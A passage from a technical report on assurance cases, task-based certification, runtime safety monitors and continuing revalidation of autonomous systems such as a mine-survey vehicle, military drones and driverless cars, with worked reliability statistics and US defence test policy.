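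*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a framework in which the assurance case changes along with the system. It notes that most earlier work on runtime updates was only weakly linked to design-time proofs. Those links matter because new data can invalidate the assumption behind a proof without affecting its mathematics, as the silt recordings did for the survey vehicle. In October 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* still listed continuously updated cases as a research goal.

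### Drafting and reviewing cases with language models

Language models can search documents and draft the structure of a case much faster than a person. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a wildfire monitoring system that had to meet European cybersecurity rules. An AI agent searched the manufacturer's files and drafted 70 cases. Of the 356 items of evidence in them, 307 cited a source document. The other 49 pointed to possible gaps in the manufacturer's documentation. The count measures traceability, so citing an irrelevant or incorrect document would still raise it.

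Models can also suggest defeaters, but researchers need a reliable way to judge them. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) studied 171 machine-generated defeaters that challenged assurance cases for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from damage. Two safety experts had rated whether each defeater identified a specific flaw, where it was and why it mattered.

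The experts gave the same rating to 42 of 75 defeaters for the reasons in the cruise-control case. They would have agreed on about 43 by chance, given how often each expert used each rating. Rohlinger and colleagues trained software on the defeaters that the experts had rated alike. The software's ratings then matched each expert's more closely than the experts' ratings matched each other. The software could save reviewers time, but its agreement with the experts doesn't establish that a highly rated defeater exposes a real fault.

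Yu and colleagues wrote standard review criteria as formal rules and gave them to four language models to review whole assurance cases. DeepSeek-R1 performed best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real problems but also invented facts and made comments too general to be useful, so the researchers concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

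The quality of the studies is also a problem. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, found 14 works on the subject, and only eight described a test of whether the technique worked. Some tests asked a model about notation that online manuals explain. Others asked it to reproduce arguments or defeaters from published papers that could have been in its training data. None of the tests showed that a model could handle a full safety argument.

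Graydon and Lehman also warn that checking a machine's draft is a different task from writing one, and that people may skip the thinking that would have exposed a weak argument. They suggest comparing models with cheaper help for engineers, such as a checklist of common defeaters.

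## Approval task by task, and safeguards that act during operation

Once testers have an assurance case, an official still has to decide what the system may do. The survey vehicle's case supports a claim about avoiding fixed obstacles in light silt, but not in heavy silt, and classifying mines needs a separate case. A single decision for the whole vehicle would either forbid tasks that testers have shown it can do or allow tasks that they haven't.

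Under task-based certification, the official approves particular tasks under particular conditions and adds to the list as evidence grows. The Department of Defense compares this to the graded certificates that people earn during training. A first approval for the survey vehicle might look like this:

| Task | Approved conditions | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the area and return | Weak currents, away from shipping routes | Regular position reports to the crew |
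| Follow the search pattern | Light silt | None |
| Classify objects | Light silt, flat sand | An analyst checks every label |

Testers judge whether the vehicle can do each task, instead of checking requirements one by one. According to the guidebook, this method has limitations: realistic scenarios take time to develop, scoring complex decisions can be subjective, and the method assumes the system will keep improving.

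Research on AI agents for military command also favours narrow approvals. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices. They concluded that these practices can't support broad claims about a whole system, but that mature versions could support narrower claims, such as those about a bounded mission. They recommend handling the remaining uncertainty by setting conditions under which an approval expires and naming a person or body responsible for it.

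### Licences, medical residents and readiness levels

A driver's licence permits someone to drive certain vehicles for certain purposes, without proving that they will never crash. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to machines. Its example is a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. Strong wind pushes the drone off course and makes its speed estimates unreliable, which is most dangerous near trees and buildings. The authority might first license it for light winds over flat ground, then for either stronger winds or obstructed ground, and only later for both together, because separate approvals would not be enough for the combination.

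Users can put the drone into service as soon as the tasks it is licensed for make it useful. A design change can invalidate the arguments behind the licence, so engineers have to renew the licence after making one. If a drone that learns in service does worse when retested, the authority may narrow its licence or operators may reset the drone to its original state. Tate and colleagues found few practical methods for turning test evidence into such licences.

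The medical-resident model of Porter and colleagues adds supervision to task-by-task approval. An autonomous fighter might start with approval for reconnaissance only. During those missions, it would record the electronic attacks it would have made, and reviewers would assess them. If the decisions were good, officials might allow such attacks with a person authorising each one. The software for the riskier task is already complete and on board, whereas in ordinary incremental fielding engineers may still have to build the next capability.

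These "shadow" decisions provide evidence from real missions at little risk, but they are never carried out. Suppose an analyst labels the survey vehicle's sonar images while the classification software records its own labels. Testers can compare thousands of labels this way. But if the software would have sent the vehicle back for a second look, the vehicle doesn't go, so testers can't see what the software would have decided next. Shadow decisions are therefore weaker evidence for tasks in which each choice affects the next.

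*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) proposes two nine-level scales for space systems. The readiness scale runs from an idea to successful missions in several programmes. On the trust scale, the system's performance must be acceptable and understandable first to the designer, then to a tester, then to operators in simulation and in real use. The researchers added the trust scale because earlier readiness scales assumed human controllers, and confidence in people doesn't automatically transfer to software.

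The levels help managers compare projects, but they are a poor basis for deciding what to permit because they include no failure rates. Docking software that had succeeded 60 times across several programmes might qualify for the top readiness level, yet 60 successes rule out only failure rates above about 5%. The top trust level requires acceptance by the whole community of operators, but they could all be wrong. The scale also appears to contain an editing error, because level 6 requires code that meets flight standards while level 7 requires only early software prototypes.

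### Human performance as a benchmark

The Department of Defense suggests using the standards for human operators as a baseline for machines. This can give testers a pass mark that commanders already understand. But the guidebook warns that a suitable standard may not exist or may not apply to the machine, and that some standards need expert interpretation.

Examiners take some abilities for granted in people, as they do in the driving test. An analyst who recognises mines on clear sand will probably notice when silt has blurred an image. Software could match the analyst on sand and then label blurred images with full confidence, so testers have to check its performance in silt separately.

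Human analysts and software can also have the same average error rate but different weaknesses. Suppose each misses 10% of mines. The analysts' misses are independent, but the software misses every mine with a plastic case, and those make up 10% of the total. Having a second analyst examine each image would reduce the share of missed mines to 1%, while adding a second copy of the software would leave it at 10%. Testers therefore need to compare the kinds of error as well as the totals.

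### How a monitor takes over

Runtime assurance surrounds complex software with simpler components that engineers can test more thoroughly. The current aviation standard, known as F3269-21, is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standards organisation ASTM lists it as active. The standard is mainly for uncrewed aircraft and divides the work among four components:

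1. An input manager checks the incoming data. It might reject a compass heading of 400 degrees, for example.
2. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with a threshold, which designers set inside the limits that the aircraft must never cross.
3. If the behaviour passes the threshold, a switch transfers control from the complex software to a recovery function.
4. The recovery function keeps the aircraft within its limits, for example by turning or climbing. The monitor may later return control to the complex software.

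The monitor can supervise a person instead of complex software. In ASTM's example of a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, it supervises the pilot. A pilot's licence is evidence of skill, but it doesn't rule out disorientation or incapacity.

Designers need to set the threshold early enough for the recovery to work. Suppose the survey vehicle approaches a rock at two metres a second and must stay at least one metre away. Detection and switching take half a second, during which it travels one metre. Its thrusters can slow it by half a metre per second every second, so its stopping distance is

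v² / 2a = 2² / (2 × 0.5) = 4 metres

With another metre allowed for sonar error, the monitor has to act when the sonar shows the rock seven metres away. But the planner routinely steers the vehicle past rocks at three metres, so a monitor that used only distance would interrupt ordinary surveys. The monitor also needs to calculate whether the vehicle is heading towards the rock.

A runtime assurance system protects only in conditions where both its monitor and its recovery function work. If the monitor can detect danger in 95% of operating conditions and the recovery function works in 90%, both work in between 85% and 90% of conditions. ASTM requires designers to work out this overlap and ensure that nobody uses the system outside it. Designers must also measure delays, prevent dangerous jolts when control changes, and detect failures in the monitor's own components.

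### Flight tests of a safety filter

The filter on the X-62A can blend two commands instead of switching abruptly between them. It predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, immediately. The smallest safety margin in that prediction is h. While h is zero or more, the filter calculates

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−βh)

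The constant β determines how early the filter intervenes. If h is in seconds and β is 1, the backup contributes 5% of the command with three seconds of margin and 37% with one second. At zero margin, it has full control.

The September 2024 tests took five flights, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. In one test, the filter kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. In another, it capped the commanded acceleration at 4 g, or four times normal gravity. The aircraft exceeded 4 g by a fraction of a g because of the delay between command and response. Under the ASTM standard, crossing a safety limit counts as a failure of the runtime assurance system, so designers following the standard would have to cap the command below that limit.

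The 14 successful test points alone rule out only failure rates above about 19%. The pilots deliberately tried to break the limits, so their tests are stronger evidence than the same number of ordinary flights, but they show less about an AI pilot, which might give commands that no human would try. The filter's model of the aircraft also left out wind.

### When the software and the monitor both fail

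Suppose the survey vehicle's software gives an unsafe command in one mission out of 1,000, and the monitor misses one unsafe command in 100. If the failures are independent and the fallback always works, an unsafe command gets through in

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 missions

As with the two obstacle sensors, the failures may share a cause. Suppose 10% of missions are in murky water, where 90% of the unsafe commands occur. The monitor fails 8.2% of the time in murky water and 0.2% of the time in clear water, which still averages 1% across all missions. The chance that an unsafe command gets through is then

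1/1,000 × (0.9 × 8.2% + 0.1 × 0.2%) = about 1 in 13,500

That is more than seven times the rate calculated for independent failures. In the worst case, a single faulty sonar causes both the software and the monitor to err every time, so the monitor provides no protection.

The fallback can also fail. If the two failures are again independent but the fallback fails one time in 20, the combined failure rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 17,000. Improving the fallback would then help much more than improving the monitor.

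### Whether a monitor reduces the evidence needed

According to the Department of Defense, a validated monitor reduces the evidence needed for certification, because testers can focus on showing that the autonomy operates within defined risk tolerances. Demonstrating a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 directly, at 95% confidence, takes about 300,000 missions without a failure. With the monitor, testers could instead run about 3,000 missions without an unsafe command and show that the monitor catches 299 unsafe commands in a row. Each result has 95% confidence, so confidence in both together is at least 90%.

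But software that gives one unsafe command in 1,000 missions would take about 299,000 missions to produce those 299 commands, so testers have to create them deliberately, in simulation or by feeding them to a real vehicle. The saving is real only if these commands resemble the software's own mistakes and occur in the same conditions, because otherwise the tests don't measure how well the monitor handles those mistakes.

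Testers also have to examine the error-handling code. On the Boeing 787, developers wrote a routine to detect and correct misaligned data packets from the aircraft's transponder. Tate and colleagues report that the developers set no standard for the routine's behaviour and didn't monitor it during testing. As a result, the developers didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long recovery took.

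A monitor reduces the test evidence needed for a danger only if it can detect that danger. The survey vehicle's monitor can measure the distance to a rock, but it can't detect that the classifier has mistaken a mine for a rock unless it can classify objects itself. The evidence for the classifier therefore has to be as strong as it would be without the monitor.

ASTM expects runtime assurance to allow upgrades to the complex software with little recertification. This is reasonable if the new software stays within the conditions the monitor was designed for. If an upgrade raises the survey vehicle's speed from two to three metres a second, its stopping distance rises from four metres to nine. The monitor, still set to intervene at seven metres, would then act too late.

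### When the fallback is unsafe or ends the mission

Stopping is often a good fallback for a vehicle on the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe how software on NASA's Curiosity rover checks the rover's condition eight times a second during a drive and stops it if, for example, it tilts too far. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so the automatic system that prevents ground collisions on US Air Force F-16s rolls the wings level and pulls up. This manoeuvre can itself be dangerous. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives requirements for such a system that prohibit the manoeuvre during landing and aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, and when a supporting subsystem has failed. These rules prevent the manoeuvre from causing an accident, but they leave the pilot without automatic protection in those situations.

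The survey vehicle may have no safe fallback either. If it is beneath a busy shipping route with a nearly empty battery, surfacing risks a collision and staying down risks losing the vehicle. A monitor can prevent this only by acting while the vehicle still has enough charge to reach open water.

Unnecessary interventions add risk. Suppose the monitor sends the vehicle to the surface by mistake in one mission out of 50, and one such ascent in 1,000 ends in a collision. These false alarms would cause a collision in one mission out of 50,000, twice the rate at which unsafe commands get through in the independent case. Operators may also stop using the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues cite research in which frequent false alarms led pilots to switch off critical warning systems.

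A fallback that keeps the vehicle safe can still prevent it from finishing its mission. If the monitor ends one survey in 20, the vehicle can't complete more than 95% of its surveys, however good its planner is. In wartime, surfacing could also reveal its position. Setting the monitor to intervene later would interrupt fewer missions but leave less time for recovery, so officials have to consider the accident rate and the completion rate together.

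When machines work as a group, one machine's fallback affects the others. A drone that circles safely after a fault may leave part of a search area uncovered. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) notes that F3269 has no mechanism for sharing the cause of a switch with the rest of the swarm. The paper proposes sending each drone's health data to the others so that they can replan. This design needs extra hardware, which makes it suitable only for drones heavier than 10 kilograms.

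## Revalidating a system in service as it and its surroundings change

Suppose officials have approved the survey vehicle for light silt. A year later, engineers have replaced its planner, dredging nearby has made the water murkier, and the crew now also uses the vehicle to inspect harbour walls. The original test results are still correct, but they come from an older planner doing a different job in clearer water. Continuing validation means repeatedly checking after approval that the evidence still applies.

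These checks are necessary because an autonomous system makes decisions using a model or training data that must keep matching its environment. The seabed can change without any change to the software. The *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* adds that many of the most damaging failures are very rare, so some will first appear in service.

| Change | What testers watch | What triggers a retest | What they repeat |
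|---|---|---|---|
| Software or hardware | Version records, differences in behaviour between versions | Any change to critical code, or a side effect of another change | Regression tests, tests of the changed part and of parts that depend on it |
| Surroundings or enemy | Sensor readings, failures, reports of new tactics | Conditions outside the tested range, or more failures than expected | Tests in the new conditions, simulated attacks |
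| Mission | The tasks and areas that operators choose | A task or area outside the approval | Analysis of the new task, tests of whatever it changes |

Testers can use the assurance case to work out how much testing to repeat. For the harbour walls, the thruster results still hold. But the sonar recordings are of separate objects on open seabed, and a continuous wall produces different echoes. The testers therefore need new perception tests, followed by tests of perception and planning together.

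A change of mission can be hard to notice. If the vehicle copes with a current slightly stronger than its approval allows, the crew may try an even stronger one next time. The engineers have changed nothing, so testers can detect the change in mission only from a record of where and when the crew uses the vehicle.

### Recording what happened

To use service records as evidence, testers need to know which software version made each decision, what information it had and what the conditions were. Salako and Muhammad describe such a log for a driverless car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned movement or intervenes. Each entry includes the software version, the inputs and tags for the conditions. Analysts can then count false alarms and missed dangers separately for one version in specific conditions, such as dry daytime city driving within a narrow range of speeds.

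Interventions are hard to score because they change what happens next. If the monitor brakes and the car avoids a collision, the braking may not have been necessary. Analysts have to estimate what would have happened without the braking, including how other drivers might have reacted. The answer depends on their model and may not be definitive.

Some failures never appear in the log. If the survey vehicle mistakes a mine for a rock, it records a rock. The crew could send divers to check a random sample of the reported rocks. If the divers check 60 out of several thousand and find no mines, up to about 5% of the reported rocks could still be mines, at 95% confidence.

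### Checks after each mission

The guidebook recommends consistency tests during post-mission maintenance to confirm that conditions are still within the limits of the system's models. A program could compare the water current, silt and sonar noise in the survey vehicle's log with the values in its tests.

Suppose 10% of missions met strong currents when officials approved the vehicle, but 9 of the latest 30 did. If the true share were still 10%, 9 or more would occur about 0.2% of the time, so the operating profile has probably changed. In the earlier obstacle tests, the vehicle succeeded in 91% of runs in calm water and 60% in strong currents. If strong currents now occur in 30% of missions, the vehicle's expected success rate falls from 88% to 82%.

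The testers can calculate this before they see any extra failures, and they need no new runs because they have already tested the vehicle in strong currents. They would need new runs if the currents were stronger than any in the tests. These checks cover only the quantities the vehicle records, and a new type of mine with a plastic case might not affect any of them.

### When failures should trigger a retest

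Suppose officials accepted a failure rate of 1%. At that rate, testers would expect two failures in 200 missions and would see six or more about 1.6% of the time. If they retest after six failures, they will rarely retest unnecessarily. But if the failure rate has doubled to 2%, there is only a 21% chance that they will see enough failures to retest within 200 missions. Even if the rate has tripled, the chance is only 56%.

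The testers wouldn't want to wait for the 200th mission if the first three all failed. However, applying the same 1.6% standard after every mission creates many more opportunities for a false alarm. A failure on the first mission has a 1% chance, which is below the standard, so it would trigger a retest by itself. The chance of at least one false alarm reaches about 5% over 200 missions and keeps rising after that.

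A sequential rule allows for repeated checks. One such rule uses a score that starts at 1. After each mission, the testers multiply the score by

probability of the result at a 3% failure rate / probability of the result at a 1% failure rate

A failure multiplies the score by 3, and a success multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. As in the betting method for combining simulated and live results, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the true failure rate is 1%, no matter how often the testers check it.

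If the testers retest when the score reaches 20, three failures in the first ten missions are enough, because they raise the score to about 23. Six failures spread evenly over 200 missions raise it only to about 14, so at that point this rule is slightly less sensitive than a single check.

A long run of successes also makes the score slow to react. After 200 missions without a failure, the score is about 0.02. If the failure rate then triples, the score will take roughly 540 missions on average to reach 20, compared with about 230 if it started from 1. Testers can avoid this delay by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, a method known as a cumulative sum chart. The 5% guarantee then no longer applies, so they must choose a threshold based on how often they can tolerate a false alarm.

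Counting failures works poorly when they are very rare. If the accepted failure rate is 1 in 10,000 missions, even a hundredfold increase would produce only about two failures in 200 missions. Testers therefore need to watch for more common warning signs, such as close approaches to obstacles and interventions by the onboard monitor.

An enemy could also prepare a new tactic without leaving a sign in the logs. The guidebook therefore recommends using red teams, groups that attack the system to find its weaknesses, even after it enters service. For the survey vehicle, a red team might bury dummy mines in mud or play sounds that interfere with the sonar. Even if these attacks fail, the vehicle may still be vulnerable to tactics the red team didn't think of. Repeated attacks also cause wear, and field tests can disrupt normal operations.

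### Testing a new version

After a software change, testers run regression tests, which repeat earlier cases to check that what used to work still does. These tests help find new faults but are a poor basis for estimating reliability. *Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance* explains that engineers' changes depend on earlier test results, which biases the estimate. If engineers adjust the planner until it passes 40 cases it used to fail, its success in those cases reveals little about how it will perform in others.

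The paper proposes comparing the old and new versions on random inputs that represent ordinary use. The calculation is

new failure rate = old failure rate + share where only the new version fails − share where only the old version fails

Suppose the old planner fails in 5% of missions. Testers simulate 10,000 missions with both planners, which behave identically in 9,880. They need to examine only the other 120 by hand, and they find 20 in which only the new planner fails and 90 in which only the old one does. The new planner's failure rate is 5% + 0.2% − 0.9%, or 4.3%. With a real vehicle, small differences in timing may change almost every path, so testers must first decide which changes in path matter.

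Engineers can also reduce retesting by separating critical software from the rest, a method called code isolation. The guidebook recommends separate development environments, thorough tests for changes to critical modules and limited tests for other changes. If the program that draws the survey vehicle's map is isolated from the program that controls its ascent, a new colour scheme on the map needs only a quick check.

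The saving depends on how complete the separation is. If the map program shares a processor with the planner, a new version could slow the planner down and make the vehicle react too late to an obstacle. Testers can look for this problem by overloading the map program and measuring the planner's response time.

Isolation costs more at the start, and critical components still need just as much testing. Retraining a neural network can change its response to any image, so testers can't check only the kinds of image it was retrained to handle better.

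### Evidence from the previous version

Regulators sometimes accept a new system because it is at least as good as an old one. French railway law requires changes to preserve the existing level of safety. In the United States, a medical device can receive simplified approval if it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much this kind of argument is worth. Let p_A be the chance that the old system fails when it has to act, and p_B the chance for the new one. The assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse is

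c = Pr(p_B ≤ p_A)

If the assessor knows p_A exactly but knows nothing else about the new system, its expected failure rate could be as high as

1 − c(1 − p_A)

When p_A is 1 in 1,000 and c is 90%, this worst case is about 10%, because the new system might fail every time if it is worse than the old one.

A few tests can remove most of this doubt. In another example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the new system's worst-case expected failure rate is 11%. Ten tests without a failure reduce it to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to about 0.1%.

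Further tests barely help, because the old system's failure rate might be exactly 1 in 1,000 and the new system might be no better, so the worst case can't fall below that figure. The assessor needs evidence that the old system may be much more reliable than that. If the assessor is 50% confident that the old system has no faults, 10,000 successful tests of the new system reduce the worst case to about 1 in 27,000.

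Littlewood and colleagues prove that using an assessor's beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one can make the new version look too reliable, even if the assessor is certain that it is no worse. Suppose the old version's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in a million. After the new version passes 100 tests, a rate of 1 in 10 is almost ruled out under this prior, and the expected failure rate is about 1 in 270,000.

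But engineers may have reduced the failure rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. A system with the lower rate has a 90% chance of passing all 100 tests, so passing them is little evidence against that rate. The expected failure rate is then about 1 in 2,100. Reducing the failure rate also makes the remaining faults harder to detect.

The value of c is hard to justify. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no practical case in which anyone had stated it as a number. For a bug fix, they suggest that 50% may be conservative, because programmers are more likely to improve software than to make it worse. Extra safety checks could support a higher value. But a more reliable component can still make the whole system worse if its specification is wrong.

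According to *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024), evidence from before a change is most useful soon after it, when the new version has little operating history. The value of this evidence also depends on how strong the analysis of the change is.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires testing after changes to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, so the survey vehicle would be exempt.

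After initial operational testing, the department must collect data on the weapon and test further changes to ensure that they haven't weakened critical safety features. Testers must use automated tools, including simulation, whenever feasible. They must also identify new operating states, such as a vehicle's hover mode. The department's head of operational testing can require tests of each new or revised state. A change to how the system moves between states may require another operational test of the whole system.

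The Department of Defense requires monitoring to identify when a system needs more tests because its design or surroundings have changed. Before a weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials check that this monitoring covers the weapon's environment, data inputs and use. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

A modified weapon needs new senior approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved and fall outside the earlier approval. The directive sets no numerical threshold, so officials must judge when a series of small updates amounts to a substantial change. Some supervised defensive weapons don't need senior approval, and the deputy secretary can waive the approval requirements for urgent military need.

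The requirements above come from the January 2023 version, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed as the latest in March 2026. On June 5, a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending.

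A separate Pentagon memorandum, signed in September 2026, prohibits the military services from repeating a safety review of the same counter-drone system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This can save time, but only if officials can recognise which changes are material.

For an October 2026 report, the US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their projects continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

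### Driverless cars in service

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles.

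Companies therefore expand in stages, using safe operation so far to support a limited extension. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety (2025)* cites work that calls this "confidence bootstrapping" and offers a conservative Bayesian method for limiting the risk. A small extension is much easier to justify than a large one. With the uniform prior, 1,000 trips without a serious failure give a 91% chance that the next 100 will also have none, but only a 50% chance for the next 1,000.

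Waymo reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. At the human fatality rate that RAND used, about 1.4 deaths would be expected over that distance, which is too few for a precise comparison. Injuries are more common, so they can be compared more precisely. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles, driven up to January 2025, with human crash data from the same cities. The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused suspected serious or fatal injuries.

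The researchers, who worked for Waymo, compared its cars' crashes with human crashes on similar roads and adjusted for where the cars drove. Police records omit many minor crashes, so comparisons of less serious injuries also depend on an estimate of how many are missing. Waymo updated its software during the miles studied, so the average combines several versions and may not describe the latest one.

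Some faults became apparent only in service. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, which is often a reasonable fallback. But she was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision.

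Two months later, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and the cars' software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. To prevent the second crash, Waymo would have had to recognise the problem and restrict the fleet within minutes of the first.

Waymo issued another software recall in December 2025 because its cars had passed stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that violations had continued after an earlier software update. A repair therefore needs its own evidence from service, even if it passes regression tests.

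In 2021, US regulators ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, but these reports don't include the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor safety incidents after cars enter service, correct safety problems and report critical incidents to the approval authority. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles also require manufacturers to report on safety in service.

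## Who runs continuous testing in the US military

Each update to a machine in service needs someone to test it, someone to judge the results and someone to accept the remaining risk. The US military has traditionally tested systems in three stages. The manufacturer first tests its own product (contractor testing), then government engineers do developmental testing, and a separate organisation does operational testing near the end.

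Christopher Collins led developmental testing at the Pentagon, and Kenneth Senechal directed testing at the Naval Air Systems Command. Their 2023 paper, *Test and Evaluation as a Continuum*, describes the problems with this sequence. The first two stages check written requirements, and usually only the third checks whether the system can do its mission. Programmes therefore discover some serious problems just before fielding, when they have little time or money left to fix them. Managers often deliver less capability to keep to the schedule.

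For example, the survey vehicle might meet a requirement to find 90% of dummy mines but produce maps that take the ship's analyst too long to read. If the analyst does not see a map until the operational test, the developer may already have finalized the design.

Collins and Senechal propose a continuum in which all three groups work from one plan, starting before the programme formally begins. Early tests would use the same mission tasks and conditions that operational testers will use later. Results would accumulate from test to test, and Collins and Senechal mention Bayesian statistics as a way to combine them. The *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* adopts the idea and extends it to systems that keep changing in service.

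The guidebook also recommends sorting data by context and use, with less emphasis on who collected them. This makes results easier to pool, but the records have to describe the context fully. For example, analysts can't explain why some Stryker vehicles were less reliable in the operational test unless the records describe who drove them and how hard.

### The working parts

To plan shared tests, a programme first lists the decisions it has to make and the data that each one requires. The Pentagon calls this table an Integrated Decision Support Key. It belongs in the programme's test strategy, a document covered by the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024). For a new version of the survey vehicle's classification software, it might look like this:

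| Decision | Data needed | Main supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Install the software on a test vehicle | Missed mines and false alarms on recorded sonar images | Developer |
| Begin sea trials | Response time on the vehicle's own computer, regression results | Automated tests |
| Release the software to crews | Missed mines on images the developer has never seen, results with ordinary crews | Operational testers |
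| Keep the software in service | Changes in sonar noise, divers' checks of reported rocks | Crews and testers |

One test event can supply data for several rows. Suppose developmental testers want 40 runs past dummy mines to check the sonar, and operational testers want 40 runs with ordinary crews to check the finished map. If ordinary crews take part in 25 of the developmental testers' 40 runs, and the logs record everything both groups need, the operational testers need only 15 more runs, for a total of 55 instead of 80.

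Savings like this require the groups to plan together, so the guidebook recommends a single test team. The think tank CNAS (2025) similarly advises programme offices to talk to testers and operators early and keep revising their measures, because a system with a good technical score may not perform well in a mission.

The team also needs automated test pipelines. When a developer submits new code, a pipeline can test each part, then the parts together, then the whole system in simulation, and stop the release if a test fails. It can repeat thousands of old cases overnight, but it can't check whether those cases still match real conditions at sea.

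Digital ranges connect simulators, recorded data and live vehicles at different sites, so developers and both groups of government testers can use the same test environment. The Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center is investing in cloud computing, faster networks and automated data handling for this purpose. The guidebook describes much of this infrastructure as still in development.

Finally, testers need to record what happens inside the machine and have the right to use the recordings. The guidebook recommends open designs with government-owned interfaces and built-in connections for recording instruments. With these designs, testers can reuse the same instruments on rival products and compare the products directly. US law already requires a modular open approach. Its disadvantages include the cost of maintaining the standards and the risk that an enemy will learn how the system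 works.

The contract has to give testers access to the recordings. If the Navy buys only the finished survey vehicle, its testers may see that the vehicle missed a mine but have no right to the sonar data and software needed to find out why. Under the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, test organisations help programme managers write contracts that give access to training data, trained models, training methods and software emulations.

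### One update from developer to crew

Suppose the survey vehicle's developer retrains its classifier to recognise plastic-cased mines. Combining the manual with the guidebook's advice gives a sequence like this:

1. The developer trains the new version on one set of images and adjusts its settings on a second. The developer and government testers then measure it on a third set that they share.
2. The pipeline repeats the old cases and checks the new version in simulation and on the vehicle's computer.
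3. The integrated test team, which must include experts in AI or autonomy, decides which sea trials are necessary. Developmental testers look for faults, and ordinary crews take part where they can.
4. The operational test agency, a separate organisation within the military service, tests the software on images that the developer has never seen and in realistic missions. It judges whether the vehicle is effective and suitable.
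5. An official outside the test organisation decides whether to release the update, and accepts the risk that remains. Richard and colleagues note that such an official weighs the testers' judgement against operational need, cost and schedule.
6. Crews install the update. Testers watch for changes in the incoming data, and the crew can return to the previous version if problems appear.

The programme manager must set the criteria for further operational tests before the system enters service. For the most important programmes, the Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) also oversees the test plans. At formal acquisition milestones, the official in step 5 is called the milestone decision authority. This official is unlikely to review every small change, so a programme that updates its software weekly also needs to decide in advance who can approve them.

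The withheld images in step 4 protect against overestimating the classifier's accuracy. Suppose the developer tries 20 versions of the classifier on the same 200 shared images and submits the one with the best score. If every version is really 80% accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 85% by luck, and it will probably fall back to 80% on new images.

In continuous testing, if the operational testers reuse the same withheld images for every update and report each score, the developer can gradually select versions that suit those images. To limit this, the manual describes a withheld set that grows over time. Testers can also retire images after a few updates and tell the developer what kind of fault they found without revealing the images.

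The manual took effect in December 2024. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which has entries up to July 2026, still lists it with no recorded changes. The manual concentrates on supervised learning and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Excluding reinforcement learning leaves a large gap for autonomous systems, because engineers often use it to train software that controls movement.

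### Speed and independence

Suppose an operational test takes four weeks to plan, run and analyse, and the developer releases an update every week. By the time the testers report, crews could be using a version four updates newer than the one tested. If the crews wait for the report, they go without four weeks of fixes.

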